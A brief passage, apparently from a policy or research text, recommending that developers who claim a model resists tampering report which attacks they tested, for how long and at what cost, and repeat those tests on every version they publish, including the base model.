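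A developer that claims tamper resistance should state which attacks it tried, for how many steps and at what cost. If it relies on that resistance, it should run the same tests on every version it plans to publish, including the base model.
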